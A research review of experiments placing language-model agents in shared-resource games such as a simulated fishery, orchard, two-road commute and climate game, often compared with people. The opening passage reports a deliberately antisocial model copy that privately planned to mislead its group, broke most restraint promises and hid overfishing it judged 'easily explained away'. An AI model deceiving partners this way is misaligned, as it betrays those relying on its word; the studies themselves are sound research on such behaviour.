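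Conversation doesn't restrain an antisocial member. It took 23.3 tons on average in the first month, when everybody else took 10. In every run, its private notes for that month included a plan to mislead the others. It promised restraint when challenged, but broke its promise in 82 per cent of the months after making one. In one published run, an antisocial agent named Luke took 30 tons in the first month and agreed to a limit of 10. It then took 12 tons twice, after noting that such a small excess could be "easily explained away", and the lake collapsed in the fourth month.

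In that run, the other four adjusted their catches to the state of the lake, but not enough to offset Luke's overfishing. The lake stood at 60 tons after the first month and still held 30 at the start of the fourth. Since Luke took 12 tons in each month between, the others must have cut their catches to roughly 6 tons each. That is an equal share of what a 60-ton lake can sustain, but to offset Luke's catch as well, they would have had to take only 4.5 tons each.

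A model's results among its own copies are a poor guide to its results in a mixed group, which is perhaps the most useful lesson for anyone planning one. GPT-4-turbo and DeepSeek-V3 scored nearly the same among their own copies but very differently in groups that included one GPT-4o-mini agent. Groups of five prosocial copies lasted the year in only 6 of 15 runs, yet a single prosocial copy among four ordinary ones did no visible harm, because it kept its catch close to theirs. Kumar and colleagues also trained a copy on texts about misaligned AI rather than about exploitative users. Groups of five such copies always collapsed, while 5 of 15 groups with only one of them survived.

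The antisocial copy is an extreme case. Its makers trained it on thousands of documents with a single message, and nobody would deploy such a model on purpose. Beliefs shifted even when antisocial documents made up just 1 per cent of the training text, but Kumar and colleagues report the fishery result for the fully trained copy. The result shows that four capable agents who can talk, see every catch and sustain the lake on their own have no dependable defence against one member who lies.

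### An orchard and a river without conversation

In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) put one restrained agent among four that deplete the resource. The agents move around a grid. At each step, they receive a text description of what they can see and answer with one action. They cannot talk to each other. They play five games of up to 400 steps on the same map, carrying over a short list of lessons they have written for themselves. The study uses three maps for each of two environments.

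In the orchard, an agent eats an apple by walking onto it. A new apple grows in that spot only while there are other apples nearby, and it grows faster when there are more of them. If agents eat all the apples in a patch, none grow back there for the rest of the game. The points an agent gets for an apple depend on the apple's colour and ripeness, and the agents have to discover how.

None of the eight recent models tested kept the orchard going for a full game when playing only with copies of itself. Claude Opus 5.5 kept it going longest and earned 13.5 points per agent, compared with 10.2 for GPT-6-Sol and 8.3 to 9.3 for the others. Restraint explains only part of that lead, because Claude also picked a far larger share of its apples at their most valuable stage. Its average of 0.84 points per apple implies about 16 apples per agent, compared with about 14 for GPT-6-Sol.

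The restraint also did not last. The orchard survived longest in the second game and for shorter periods in later games. From the third game on, almost all the Claude agents had written down that holding back brings no benefit because the others strip the trees anyway. The other agents were also copies of Claude. People who stop conserving when they see others overuse a resource behave in much the same way, although the agents could see only part of the orchard and had no way to make agreements.

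Guo and colleagues then gave the five seats to five different models: Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6-Sol and one open model each from the GLM, DeepSeek and Qwen families. The group stripped the orchard about as fast as the weaker models did on their own, and Claude's advantage in points disappeared. One of Claude's notes reads, "Apples held back mostly go to others." It still waited for apples to reach their best stage, but it no longer left any to regrow. The agents could fire a beam that put another player out of action for 12 steps, but Claude noted that using it on the worst offender had changed nothing.

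The second environment poses a public-good problem. Apples grow only while a shared river is clean enough, and cleaning earns nothing directly. In the mixed group, Claude kept cleaning and did a growing share of the work, while DeepSeek and Qwen almost stopped. The mixed group ate more apples than any single-model group except Claude's. But Claude earned far less than it had among copies of itself, and the models that cleaned least gained the most.

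A further experiment helps explain why the same agent persisted at the river and gave up in the orchard. Guo and colleagues had five copies of GPT-6-Luna play, telling each to care either about the whole group or only about its own score, and varied the number of each type. In the orchard, the selfish agents earned more whatever the others did. At the river, a lone cooperator among four selfish agents earned more than a selfish agent in a group with no cooperator, because nobody can eat unless someone cleans. The other agents can't take away what a cleaner adds, but they can pick any apple that a cooperator leaves on the tree. In the orchard, as on the lake, one player's restraint is too small to offset overuse by four others.

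Three maps and one restrained model provide limited evidence, and the five games on each map aren't independent, because the agents carry lessons from one game to the next. The notes still deserve some weight because the software puts them into the prompt for the next game, so they can influence what the agent does as well as explain what it did.

### Whether agents respond to one another

When agents cut back, they may be reacting to the other players or only to the shrinking stock. Willis and colleagues had models write programs, which anyone can run against every possible history to tell the two reactions apart. They collected 512 programs for each combination of three small commercial models, two instructions ("collective" or "selfish") and three games.

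The programs differ by game. In the public goods game, few cooperate when the others don't. In the collective-risk dilemma, many stop contributing once enough others contribute, as the adaptive players in the theoretical models do. In the common-pool game, they respond mainly to how much of the stock is left and less to what the others did. A person who shares a resource with agents of this last kind could expect them to reward restraint only through its effect on the stock.

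Group size made a large difference to welfare, which is measured from 0 per cent for the worst possible outcome to 100 per cent for the best. In groups of 64, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached only half of the attainable welfare in the common-pool game, even when every program came from a collective instruction. Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who, over 2,000 generations, copied the model and instruction of peers who earned more.

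| Game | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 65% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 91% | 15% |

With four players, some groups happen to contain only collective programs, and these earn enough that others copy them. In groups of 64 that hardly ever happens, and selfish instructions take over. Results from lakes with five fishers may therefore overstate how well hundreds of agents would share a service. However, these programs cannot talk to one another, so agents that can may do better.

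In the experiments so far, the prompt explains how the resource works, at least in outline. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues don't tell the agents how effort determines the harvest or how the harvest affects future stock, so the agents have to infer both from results. Agents can see how well some of the others are doing, punish another agent at some loss to themselves, and vote each round on a group rule written in plain language. The study compares seven models, with ten trials per condition and at most 50 rounds per trial. A trial ends early if the stock collapses or any agent starves, so a group can also fail by harvesting too little.

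When the resource regrew quickly, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often came close to the limit of 50 rounds and outlasted all the others. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o groups typically lasted around 30 rounds and hardly changed their group rules. When regrowth was slow, giving the agents altruistic norms at the start helped the larger models but not the smaller ones, which collapsed early whatever their norms.

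Gupta and colleagues then removed parts of the design for three of the models. Without the vote and without information about how others were doing, groups lasted 16 rounds on average. With the information alone they lasted 18, and with the vote alone 27. Groups that began with selfish norms lasted 38 rounds with the vote alone. The effect varied by model, and GPT-4o lasted only 17 rounds with the vote alone. Agents do respond to their partners, but seeing who earns most can draw their attention to whoever is overharvesting at that moment, and copying that agent speeds up the collapse.

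### Why people cannot be read off these groups

Five copies of one model that read almost the same prompt tend to choose the same catch, especially under GovSim's setting that makes the model always choose its most likely next word. No mixed group has this advantage, because a person in the group must guess what the others will take. In the replication, GPT-4-turbo groups caught exactly 120 tons per member in every run, which is hard to explain unless all five agents chose 10 tons in the first month, before they had spoken.

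The disruptive members are also poor models of a person who overfishes. GPT-4o-mini takes too much because it misjudges how much fishing the lake can sustain, and it corrects itself after one polite message. The antisocial copy lies throughout. A person may overfish for other reasons, such as resentment at an earlier slight or real money paid at the end of the session, and may respond differently to the same message. These runs don't show whether people would respond to an overfishing agent by taking as much as it does, taking less to compensate, or leaving their catch unchanged.

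Agents may not treat people as they treat each other, either. Kumar and colleagues also had their models play a trust game, in which the model can send up to 10 dollars to a partner, the amount is tripled, and some of it may be returned. When the record showed ten exchanges with almost nothing returned, the antisocial model sent 8 cents if the partner was described as a person and 7.19 dollars if a random device was said to decide the return. The partners existed only in the prompt, so the description alone changed how much the model sent. In GovSim, every other player is a fisherman with a first name, and its runs don't show whether an agent would leave more or less fish for a player it knew to be a person.

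## People and language models tested separately in the same games

Researchers can compare people with language models by having them play the same game in separate groups. These experiments show what behavior each would bring to a mixed group and whether language models could stand in for people when a researcher tests a design, but not how people and models react to each other.

### Commons Harvest

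In *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) had people and GPT-4 agents play Commons Harvest, a game much like the orchard in which Guo and colleagues tested newer models. Six trees hold up to 64 apples, and a tree that loses its last apple is permanently lost. The researchers told the people to collect as many apples as possible.

A bot that harvests without restraint plays in every episode. The software also strikes the orchard one, two or three times per episode. In each strike, each apple on a tree with more than one apple has a 30, 50 or 70 per cent chance of being removed. These combinations make nine scenarios, which every group played in order from the mildest to the harshest.

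The bot also plays with the people, so the human groups are already mixed in a limited sense. The people and the bot share a stock that can run out, and the bot overuses it, but no language model runs the bot.

The people steered with a keyboard. For the agents, software converted each view into a text map and then into a short description, which GPT-4 used to choose an action. After each scenario, an agent answered 20 questions about it, and the software saved some of the answers as memories for the next scenario. In the half of the conditions that allowed communication, people sent ten-second voice messages and agents wrote messages of up to 50 words. Both had to label each message as one of six types, such as a question or a proposal for the group.

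### The resilience score

The study's main measure comes from Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative Resilience in Artificial Intelligence Multiagent Systems*. It compares how an indicator of the group's welfare develops after a disruption with how it develops without one. Suppose the disruption comes at time *t*ᵢ, the indicator reaches its lowest point at *t*f, and the recovery period ends at *t*r. Let *F* be the area under the disrupted curve between *t*ᵢ and *t*f, divided by the area under the undisturbed curve over the same period. *G* is the same ratio for the period from *t*f to *t*r. The score is

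*J* = [*t*ᵢ + *F*(*t*f − *t*ᵢ) + *G*(*t*r − *t*f)] / *t*r.

For example, suppose an orchard would have 40 apples throughout a 250-step episode if undisturbed, but a shock comes at step 50. The orchard averages 30 apples over the next 50 steps, while the number is falling, and 32 over the remaining 150. Then *F* is 0.75, *G* is 0.8, and the score is (50 + 37.5 + 120) / 250 = 0.83. A score of 1 means that the group did as well as it would have without the shock.

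The Commons Harvest study calculates this score for four indicators: the number of apples, the number of intact trees, how equally the players share the harvest, and "satiation", which reflects how long players wait between apples. It combines the four scores with a harmonic mean, which is 4 divided by the sum of their reciprocals. If the apples score 0.83, the trees 0.3 and the other two 1, the ordinary average is 0.78 but the harmonic mean is 0.61. Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) explain in *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas* that the harmonic mean penalises poor performance on any single indicator, so a group can't make up for lost trees by sharing the apples equally.

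Unlike the 2024 formula, the one printed in the 2025 and 2026 papers multiplies by the length of each period twice. This would give the undisturbed group in the example a score of about 100 instead of 1. It is presumably a notation error, since the scores discussed in the 2025 paper are on the scale of the 2024 formula.

The score also includes the time before a shock in full. A group that loses every apple at step 200 of 250 still gets 0.8 for apples, while one that loses them at step 50 gets 0.2. Groups can therefore be compared fairly only if their shocks come at the same time.

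### More apples left by people

Human groups had higher resilience scores than the GPT-4 agents in every scenario, and the human scores changed little as shocks became more frequent and severe. Without communication, the agents' scores fell sharply as the scenarios became harder. With communication, their scores declined little in several intermediate scenarios and dropped steeply only when shocks were both frequent and severe.

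The people also left more apples and trees than the agents. The agents usually stripped the orchard by the end of an episode, while the people usually did not. Communication made little difference to how much the people left. It noticeably increased how much the agents left, but they still left less than the people. People had less to gain from communicating because their scores were already high.

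The people and the agents waited about equally long between apples, so the people did not simply harvest more slowly. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues suggest that people left the last apple on a tree, while the agents took it. That would explain the results, but counting how often each group took a last apple would test the explanation more directly.

People may also have protected the trees by keeping the bot away from them. The researchers suspect this is why the harvest was slightly less equal when players could communicate. If so, players compensated for the bot in a way that is impossible in the fishing game, where a fisher can offset another's catch only by taking less.

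In a further experiment, only people played, for 1,000 steps with slower regrowth. The researchers left out the agents because the agents' orchards had collapsed before step 250. On average, the people kept about a quarter of the apples and 60 per cent of the trees, or roughly 16 apples on three or four trees. When they could communicate, their resilience score stayed above 0.79 in every scenario.

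### Limits of the orchard comparison

The choice of baseline may account for part of the gap in resilience scores. The original method compares each group with its own undisturbed play. The 2025 study instead uses one reference value per indicator for all four conditions (people and agents, each with and without communication). For each indicator, the researchers averaged five episodes per condition, took the median of each average curve over time, and used the median of the four results as the reference value.

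Suppose people keep 40 apples when undisturbed and agents keep 20, with or without communication. The shared baseline is then 30. If a shock costs each group a quarter of its apples, the people have 30 left and the agents 15. Both groups are at 75 per cent of their own baselines, but the people are at 100 per cent of the shared baseline and the agents at 50 per cent. The researchers had good reason to switch to a shared baseline, since scores based on different baselines aren't comparable between groups, but the new score mixes how well a group recovers with how many apples it normally keeps. This problem doesn't affect the finding that people left more apples and trees.

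The main text doesn't state how many people or groups took part. If the nine scenarios rest on as few episodes as the baseline does, one unusually careful group could change the overall result. The scenarios also came in a fixed order, so players had the most practice when they reached the hardest ones. The people's steady scores could therefore mean that the shocks hardly affected them, or that they were learning fast enough to offset them.

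GPT-4 is also an old model, and newer ones do much better in GovSim. But the recent models that Guo and colleagues tested also failed to preserve their orchard, which makes it less likely that the problem is specific to GPT-4. No people played the orchard game, so whether newer models would still do worse than people is unknown.

People talked in Spanish while they played, whereas agents wrote in English between moves. When the researchers mapped all the messages by meaning, those of people and agents formed separate clusters. The researchers interpret this as a fundamental difference in how the two communicate, but short spoken remarks and prompted written ones might well form separate clusters even if people had produced both. The message types are more informative. Both people and agents mainly reported what they saw and made few proposals or agreements. The groups that Ostrom studied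 used talk to settle on a common limit, so the small benefit people got from talking here is weak evidence of what that kind of talk could do.

### A similar average from different responses

A group of language models can match the overall behaviour of a group of people without its members deciding as people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prisoner's dilemma on a network, a game with no shared resource to use up. The study used data from a large earlier experiment with people and placed language-model agents in the same networks.

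In each round, a player chooses to cooperate or defect, and the choice applies to all neighbours. Two neighbours who both cooperate earn 7 each. A defector earns 10 from a cooperating neighbour, who gets nothing, and two defectors get nothing from each other. A player with four neighbours, two of whom cooperate, therefore earns 14 by cooperating and 20 by defecting. The prompts called the two choices "green" and "brown" to make it less likely that a model would recognise the game.

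One network was a grid of 625 players with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 players with between 2 and 16 neighbours each. In a second version of each network, the neighbours changed every round. The researchers first ran nine open models on the grid and chose a version of Llama 4 for the rest of the study because its average cooperation was closest to that of people. The table shows how often individual players cooperated, with the standard deviation between players in brackets.

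| Network | People | Llama 4 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, fixed neighbours | 37% (17 points) | 29% (7 points) |
| Uneven, fixed neighbours | 41% (16 points) | 31% (15 points) |
| Grid, changing neighbours | 29% (21 points) | 24% (5 points) |
| Uneven, changing neighbours | 32% (21 points) | 36% (9 points) |

Cooperation among the agents fell early and then levelled off, as it did among people. This similarity is weaker evidence than it looks, because the researchers had picked the model for its closeness to the human average. They did not select for variety between players, and the agents differed from one another less than people did, especially on the grid. Agents running Qwen3-32B, which the researchers tested as a check, also varied less than people.

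Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues also simulated players who each cooperated at random with a probability equal to the human average. On the uneven network with fixed neighbours, their distribution was closer to the human one than the Llama agents' was. The agents did worse partly because their average cooperation rate was too low, but this is still a poor result for a model meant to represent individual people.

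People and agents differed even more in how they responded to other players. People's chance of cooperating changed roughly linearly with the share of neighbours who had cooperated in the previous round, and the relationship depended on whether they had just cooperated or defected themselves. The agents' responses were often steeper and less regular. On the grid with fixed neighbours, the agents' chance of cooperating differed from people's by an average of 39 percentage points after they had cooperated and 22 points after they had defected. After defecting, their slope also ran in the opposite direction from people's.

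Replacing a fifth of the agents with players who chose at random reduced these errors to 25 and 16 points. Some people in the original experiment may have played without a stable strategy, so some randomness is realistic. But randomness alone did not reproduce how people respond to their neighbours.

For a mixed group, these responses matter more than the average. A researcher who used such agents in place of people might predict the usual level of cooperation fairly well but still be badly wrong about what people would do when one player starts to take more.

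### Companies and a settlement on Mars

*Evaluating LLM Agents as Human Simulators in Climate Social Dilemmas* (2026) describes a game in which the models look more generous than in the orchard game. Three companies decide over ten rounds how much of their capital to spend on limiting climate change. Spending lowers the chance of disasters that hurt all three and raises the spending company's public sustainability score, which may attract investors.

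Companies run by GPT-4.1 and o4-mini spent far more than software trained to maximise each company's own profit, and more even than a simulated planner that maximised the companies' total profit. Some of this excess seems to come from poor arithmetic, because the models spent less when the prompt included a table of costs and benefits. They also spent less when the prompt described the same choice without mentioning climate, but still more than the planner.

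For the comparison with people, three participants played the game once, and they also spent more than the profit-maximising software. One group can't show how much groups of people vary. No people played the investors, so the researchers replayed investment decisions from a run with language models, matching them to the companies by sustainability score.

The investors can remove the dilemma. In the version of the game that *InvestESG* (2024) analyses, a company earns more by spending on climate protection if at least two of the three investors care only about sustainability, so high spending can be a selfish choice. When the later study gave its investor agents motives in the proportions found in a survey of real investors, about half had no interest in sustainability. The companies spent less, and those run by GPT-4.1 spent less than even the profit-maximising software.

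Communication also had the opposite effect from the one in the orchard. Companies that could negotiate agreed to spend less, because they no longer had to outspend one another to attract investors. This brought their spending closer to the planner's. Whether talk increases restraint evidently depends on what the players stand to gain from an agreement.

*Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025) uses a larger set of human data, but takes it from an earlier study. Port of Mars is a collective-risk game in which five settlers divide their time between their own projects and "system health", the infrastructure that keeps them all alive. Some cards, which the researchers call dirty, earn a player points but damage the infrastructure. Players don't know which accidents are in the deck of event cards, and they face more of them as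 system health declines.

The earlier study used a survey to sort people into four cultural outlooks. Slumbers and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash agents a short description of each outlook and compared the agents' patterns with people's. Health spending may be scaled differently for people and agents, so those figures are comparable only within each column.

| Outlook | Dirty cards used, people | Dirty cards used, agents | Health spending, people | Health spending, agents |
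|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical individualist | 14.3% | 15% | 51.4 | 13 |
| Egalitarian individualist | 14% | 13% | 52.5 | 17 |
| Hierarchical communitarian | 11.5% | 7% | 51.7 | 34 |
| Egalitarian communitarian | 8% | 4% | 47.5 | 32 |

When ranked by use of dirty cards, the four outlooks fall in the same order for the agents as for people. But outlook made no significant difference to people's health spending, while the communitarian agents spent about twice as much on health as the individualist ones. Describing someone's values to the model apparently led it to exaggerate them. The researchers acknowledge that they ran only two of the four checks they consider necessary before such agents can stand in for people.

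In another set of games, agents with different levels of concern for others kept the settlement alive 81 per cent of the time, or 71 per cent when they could not hold meetings. Slumbers and colleagues note that groups of people survived less often in recent online experiments. But the researchers chose the mix of selfish and generous agents, so the agents' survival rate partly reflects that choice.

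### One sentence in the prompt

A small change in wording can alter how much a model takes from a common pool. Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026), in *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, had seven models each play one round of an extraction game in which four players each take between 0 and 30 tokens. If they take *X* in total, each token is worth 2.3 − 0.025*X*, or nothing if *X* is above 92. The group does best if everyone takes 11.5, which earns each player about 13.2. Selfish players would each take 18.4 and earn about 8.5.

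The researchers then added a line to the prompt with an extraction already filled in, and measured how much more likely the model became to choose that number. They presented the number in four ways:

| How the prompt presented the number | Average increase in its probability |
|---|---|
| Pre-selected, and the model can change it | 53 points |
| Pre-filled, and the model may keep it or choose another | 70 points |
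| Shown by default, and the model should select whatever it prefers | 42 points |
| Suggested by the system | 70 points |

Individual models varied much more than these averages. When the pre-filled number was 26, Qwen3.5-9B chose it with a probability of 27, 90, 0 and 90 per cent under the four wordings, in the table's order. Four players taking 26 each would extract 104 tokens and ruin the pool. The permissive wording weakened the effect of good suggestions as well as bad ones, so it is not a remedy for overuse.

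In an earlier experiment by Montero-Porras and others, people also moved their extraction towards a pre-filled number at first, but the effect faded over repeated rounds once the number was removed. The models' initial response to the default was about as strong or stronger, but they played only one round, so it is unknown whether the effect would fade. They also had to answer without reasoning first, and an agent that works through the payoffs might be better at resisting a bad suggestion.

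### Differences that recur

Four differences between people and models stand out from these experiments, but most of them rest on very few models or games.

| Difference | Games | Models compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Agents vary less from one another | Prisoner's dilemma | Llama 4, with Qwen3-32B as a check |
| Agents respond differently to others' last move | Prisoner's dilemma | Llama 4 |
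| Agents hold back less as the resource runs out | Commons Harvest | GPT-4 |
| Agents' choices depend heavily on wording | Extraction, threshold and climate games | Seven models in the first two games, but no people received the same four wordings |

Only the difference in restraint comes from comparing people and models directly on a stock that can run out, and the extraction experiment is a reason to treat that result with caution too. The GPT-4 agents in Commons Harvest used a particular set of prompts, and the study did not test how much of the gap would remain if the same rules were worded differently.

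The direction of the gap between agents and people also changes from game to game. Agents preserved less than people in the orchard and cooperated somewhat less in most versions of the prisoner's dilemma. Both the agents and the three people spent more than the planner on climate protection. These results don't support a general claim that language models are more or less cooperative than people.

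## People and language-model agents sharing one resource

Searches of preprints, the medical literature and the wider web in October 2026 found no experiment in which people and language-model agents share a renewable resource. A few studies come close. In the study by Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues, people share the orchard with a bot that overharvests. In the game that *Serotonin and Social Norms* describes, a computer controls how much a person's partners take from a resource that grows back. Neither study has a language model playing alongside people.

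The best available evidence comes from a congestion game, which has no stock to exhaust.

### Two roads and a warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, had commuters choose between two identical roads every morning. If *n* of the *N* commuters take a road, the trip on it lasts

20 + 80*n*/*N* minutes.

A trip takes about 20 minutes on a nearly empty road, 60 on a road with half the commuters, and 100 on a road with all of them. If a share *p* of the commuters take the first road and the rest take the second, the average trip lasts 60 + 160(*p* − ½)² minutes, which is lowest when they split evenly. An even split is also stable. With ten cars on each road, a driver who switches becomes the eleventh car on the other road and needs 64 minutes instead of 60.

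The agents ran on GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, which answered without reasoning first. Each prompt contained a description of the roads, the agent's own choices and travel times over the last five days, and an instruction to consider how other drivers might react to the same information. The agent chose a road and gave a one-sentence reason. It could not communicate with the others.

Only the morning's traffic broadcast varied. For each version, the researchers ran 50 agents for 60 mornings, ten times over.

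| Broadcast | Average trip | Agents changing roads each morning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 99% |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 min | 66% |
| A tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 min | 71% |
| The tip plus a warning | 95 min | 7% |

The warning added that "many drivers are expected to see this same information and switch to" the road in the tip, which might then become congested.

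Without a broadcast warning, nearly all the agents left the slow road at once and crowded the other one. With the warning, about 96 per cent of them used the same road and stayed there. When 47 agents are on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes, and any one agent could cut its trip to 26.4 minutes by switching. Hardly any did, and all ten groups were still crowding one road after 100 mornings. In matching runs with 20 agents, those that reached the emptier road almost always went back to the crowded one the next morning.

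In one run, 89 per cent of the agents' stated reasons mentioned other drivers switching roads or crowding onto one road. We can't tell from these reasons how the model arrived at a choice, but they fit the pattern. Every agent ran on the same model and read the same sentence, so they all tried to avoid crowding that didn't happen.

### The same roads with people only

In early September 2026, 240 people recruited online played the game in twelve groups of 20, for 40 mornings. Half the groups saw the previous day's travel times, and the other half saw the tip with the warning. Each person received £4.50 plus a bonus of up to £2, which was larger if their own average trip was shorter.

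All twelve groups stayed close to an even split. The average trip took 62.0 minutes in the groups that saw travel times and 61.8 in the groups that saw the warning, about what 20 people would get if they each chose by tossing a coin. Groups of 20 agents averaged 73 minutes when they saw travel times and 96 when they saw the warning.

Some people nearly always took the road in the tip, others nearly always avoided it, and most kept to their habit throughout the session. In the groups that saw the warning, these habits roughly balanced out, and 51 per cent of choices went to the road in the tip. The agents almost all behaved alike. Of 100 agents that received the warning, 98 took that road on fewer than one morning in ten. Variety among people is a plausible reason for their success, but the experiment did not test it separately.

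### Twenty-four mixed rooms

In the middle of the month, another 240 people played in 24 rooms of 20 seats. Eight rooms had 5 agents, eight had 10 and eight had 15. All the players saw the tip with the warning. The researchers told the people that some players were AI-controlled, but not how many or which ones, and the agents' prompts did not mention people.

The table leaves out the first five mornings and includes the earlier unmixed groups for comparison.

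| Agents among 20 seats | People's average trip | Agents' average trip | Room average | People's choices of the road in the tip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61.8 min | – | 61.8 min | 51% |
| 5 | 61.3 min | 61.2 min | 61.3 min | 65% |
| 10 | 57.2 min | 66.5 min | 61.9 min | 83% |
| 15 | 43.5 min | 80.2 min | 71.0 min | 91% |
| 20 | – | 96 min | 96 min | – |

The agents played as they had among themselves and almost never took the road in the tip. The people did all the adjusting.

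With 15 agents, the room's average trip was only a minute longer than the lowest average the five people could achieve if all the agents took the same road. When the 15 agents take one road and the 5 people take the other, the agents' trip lasts 20 + 80 × 15/20 = 80 minutes and the people's lasts 20 + 80 × 5/20 = 40, so the average is (15 × 80 + 5 × 40)/20 = 70 minutes. Anyone who switched to the agents' road would raise that average by making the busier road even slower.

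The agents had much longer trips than the people, but the people's choices did not lengthen the agents' trips. If the five people had chosen as people did in the all-human groups, about 3 of the 20 cars would have used the emptier road, with trips of 32 minutes there and 88 on the other. People would have averaged about 59 minutes and agents about 86. Moving to the emptier road saved the people about 16 minutes and the agents about 6, so both were better off, but the gap between them widened.

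When 5 agents take one road, 10 of the 15 people (67 per cent) must take the other to split the traffic evenly. 65 per cent of people did so, and people and agents had equally long trips.

With 10 agents, an even split requires all 10 people to take the other road, and then every trip lasts 60 minutes. People averaged less than that because some of them did not move. If eight people take the emptier road and two stay with the agents, the eight need 52 minutes, while the two and the agents need 68. The people's average is then 55.2 minutes. An average for all the people in a room may therefore not show inequality among them, just as the room average does not show the difference between people and agents.

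### Finding the road the agents avoided

In the rooms with 15 agents, the agents stayed on one road, so after the first few mornings the tip always named the other. People took the road in the tip 62 per cent of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and 95 per cent of the time in the last ten rounds. With 10 agents, the share rose from 64 to 87 per cent. With 5 agents, the less crowded road kept changing, and people chose it about as often late in the session as early on.

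People could have learned this by staying on a road after a quick trip and leaving it after a slow one. In the mixed rooms, the average person changed roads after 73 per cent of slow mornings but only 22 per cent of quick ones. In the all-human groups that saw the warning, the figures were 47 and 43 per cent. In those groups, a road that was quick one day was no more likely to be the better choice the next, because traffic was split almost evenly between the roads and kept shifting.

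Someone who follows this rule doesn't need to know what the agents are doing, or even how many there are. At the end of the session, 230 people estimated what share of their room was agents. Their average estimates were 63, 67 and 69 per cent, when the true shares were 25, 50 and 75 per cent. The last estimate is close, but probably only because people guessed about two-thirds in every kind of room. We can't tell from one question after the game what they believed while playing. But people in the 5-agent rooms overestimated the agents' share by 38 percentage points on average, so they are very unlikely to have chosen their roads by working out how many agents there were.

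### Objections to the experiment

In their main preregistered test, Ezaki and colleagues examined whether traffic becomes less even as the number of agents rises. They grouped the rooms into eight blocks, each with one room of every composition. In all eight blocks, traffic was less even with 15 agents than with 5. If agents made no difference and the blocks were independent, the probability of this result would be 1 in 256.

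The blocks may not be independent, because the researchers recruited participants for two blocks at a time, and people who sign up at the same hour may resemble each other in ways that affect both blocks. If each pair of blocks counts as one unit, the probability is 1 in 16. Later sessions linked more of the blocks, and counting linked blocks together leaves two units and a probability of 1 in 4. With so few units, no result could have passed the usual 5 per cent threshold.

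This objection is fair, but the registered test could not have provided much evidence about people. If 15 agents stay on one road, that road carries at least three-quarters of the traffic whatever the people do. The test mostly confirms that the agents behaved in mixed groups as they had on their own. The evidence that people adapted comes from the change within sessions and from the comparison with all-human groups, neither of which was part of the registered test.

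Recruitment order could bias comparisons between rooms. The researchers filled the 5-agent rooms first, because these needed the most people, and the 15-agent rooms last, so people who arrived later tended to play with more agents. If later arrivals also differed from earlier ones in patience or attention, that could explain some of the difference between rooms. Arrival order is less likely to explain a rise from 62 to 95 per cent among the same people within one session.

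The researchers also changed their plan after seeing results from 18 rooms, when they decided to rerun the other six. A server fault had stopped two rooms with 5 agents, and four rooms with 15 agents had not filled. Reruns like these can bias a study if a team keeps collecting data until the numbers look right, but the original plan had already fixed the total at 24 rooms. Traffic in the four late rooms with 15 agents was also slightly more even than in the first four, so the late rooms weakened the trend, if anything. The registration was still under embargo when the paper appeared, so outsiders could not yet check the full history of changes.

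People and agents also received slightly different tasks. Only the agents were asked to consider how others might react, which may explain some of the agents' avoidance. People also had a little money at stake. Someone who averaged 43.5 minutes over the session earned a bonus of £1.41, compared with £1 for an average of 60 minutes.

The most serious limit on the result is that it depends on the model. All 24 mixed rooms used GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The researchers tested other models and settings only in groups of 50 agents, with five runs for each combination:

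| Model and setting | Average trip, tip only | Average trip, tip and warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, no reasoning | 65 min | 94 min |
| GPT-5.4-mini, low reasoning | 67 min | 70 min |
| GPT-5.4-mini, medium reasoning | 62 min | 75 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | 68 min | 78 min |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium reasoning (its default) | 92 min | 90 min |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85 min | 88 min |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 78 min | 83 min |

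When GPT-5.4-mini reasoned first, the warning still lengthened the average trip, but by much less than without reasoning. GPT-6 Luna did worse with reasoning. Without it, the warning added about 10 minutes, but at the default setting the agents crowded one road even without the warning. Changing the broadcast also shortened trips for GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning. The average fell to 83 minutes with one paraphrase of the warning, and to 86 when the original warning included yesterday's travel times.

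The gap between people and agents could therefore be much smaller with a different reasoning setting. With low reasoning, GPT-5.4-mini took the road in the tip about 26 per cent of the time. Nobody has run a mixed room with this setting, but at that rate about 4 of 15 agents would take that road. If all five people took it too, the split would be roughly 9 to 11. People would average about 56 minutes and agents about 62, a gap of 6 minutes instead of 37.

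### When compensation costs the person who does it

On the roads, people offset the agents' behaviour by doing what was best for themselves. Suppose 17 cars are on one road and 3 on the other. A driver who moves to the emptier road cuts their trip from 88 minutes to 36, saving 52 minutes. The 16 drivers left behind save 4 minutes each and the 3 already on the emptier road lose 4 each, so the other drivers also save 52 minutes in total.

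In a fishery, a person who makes up for others' overfishing gives up some of their own catch. If three agents take 12 tons each from the full GovSim lake, the two people can keep it full only by taking 7 tons each. Someone who cuts their catch from 10 tons to 7 loses 3 tons that month, and the lake holds 6 tons more the next month than it would have otherwise. The person gets back 1.2 of those 6 tons if all five fishers share them equally, and none if the agents take them all.

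Cutting back can still leave a person better off over a year if it prevents a collapse, but only if the other person cuts back too. A driver on the busy road, by contrast, can benefit from switching roads even if no one else does.

Repeating whatever has just turned out well works on the roads but could be disastrous on the lake. A driver who makes a wrong choice loses time the same morning. A fisher who takes 12 tons instead of 10 has a better month, and under this rule will take 12 again. Bad months come only once the stock is low, and by then a fisher can't easily tell whose earlier catches caused the decline.

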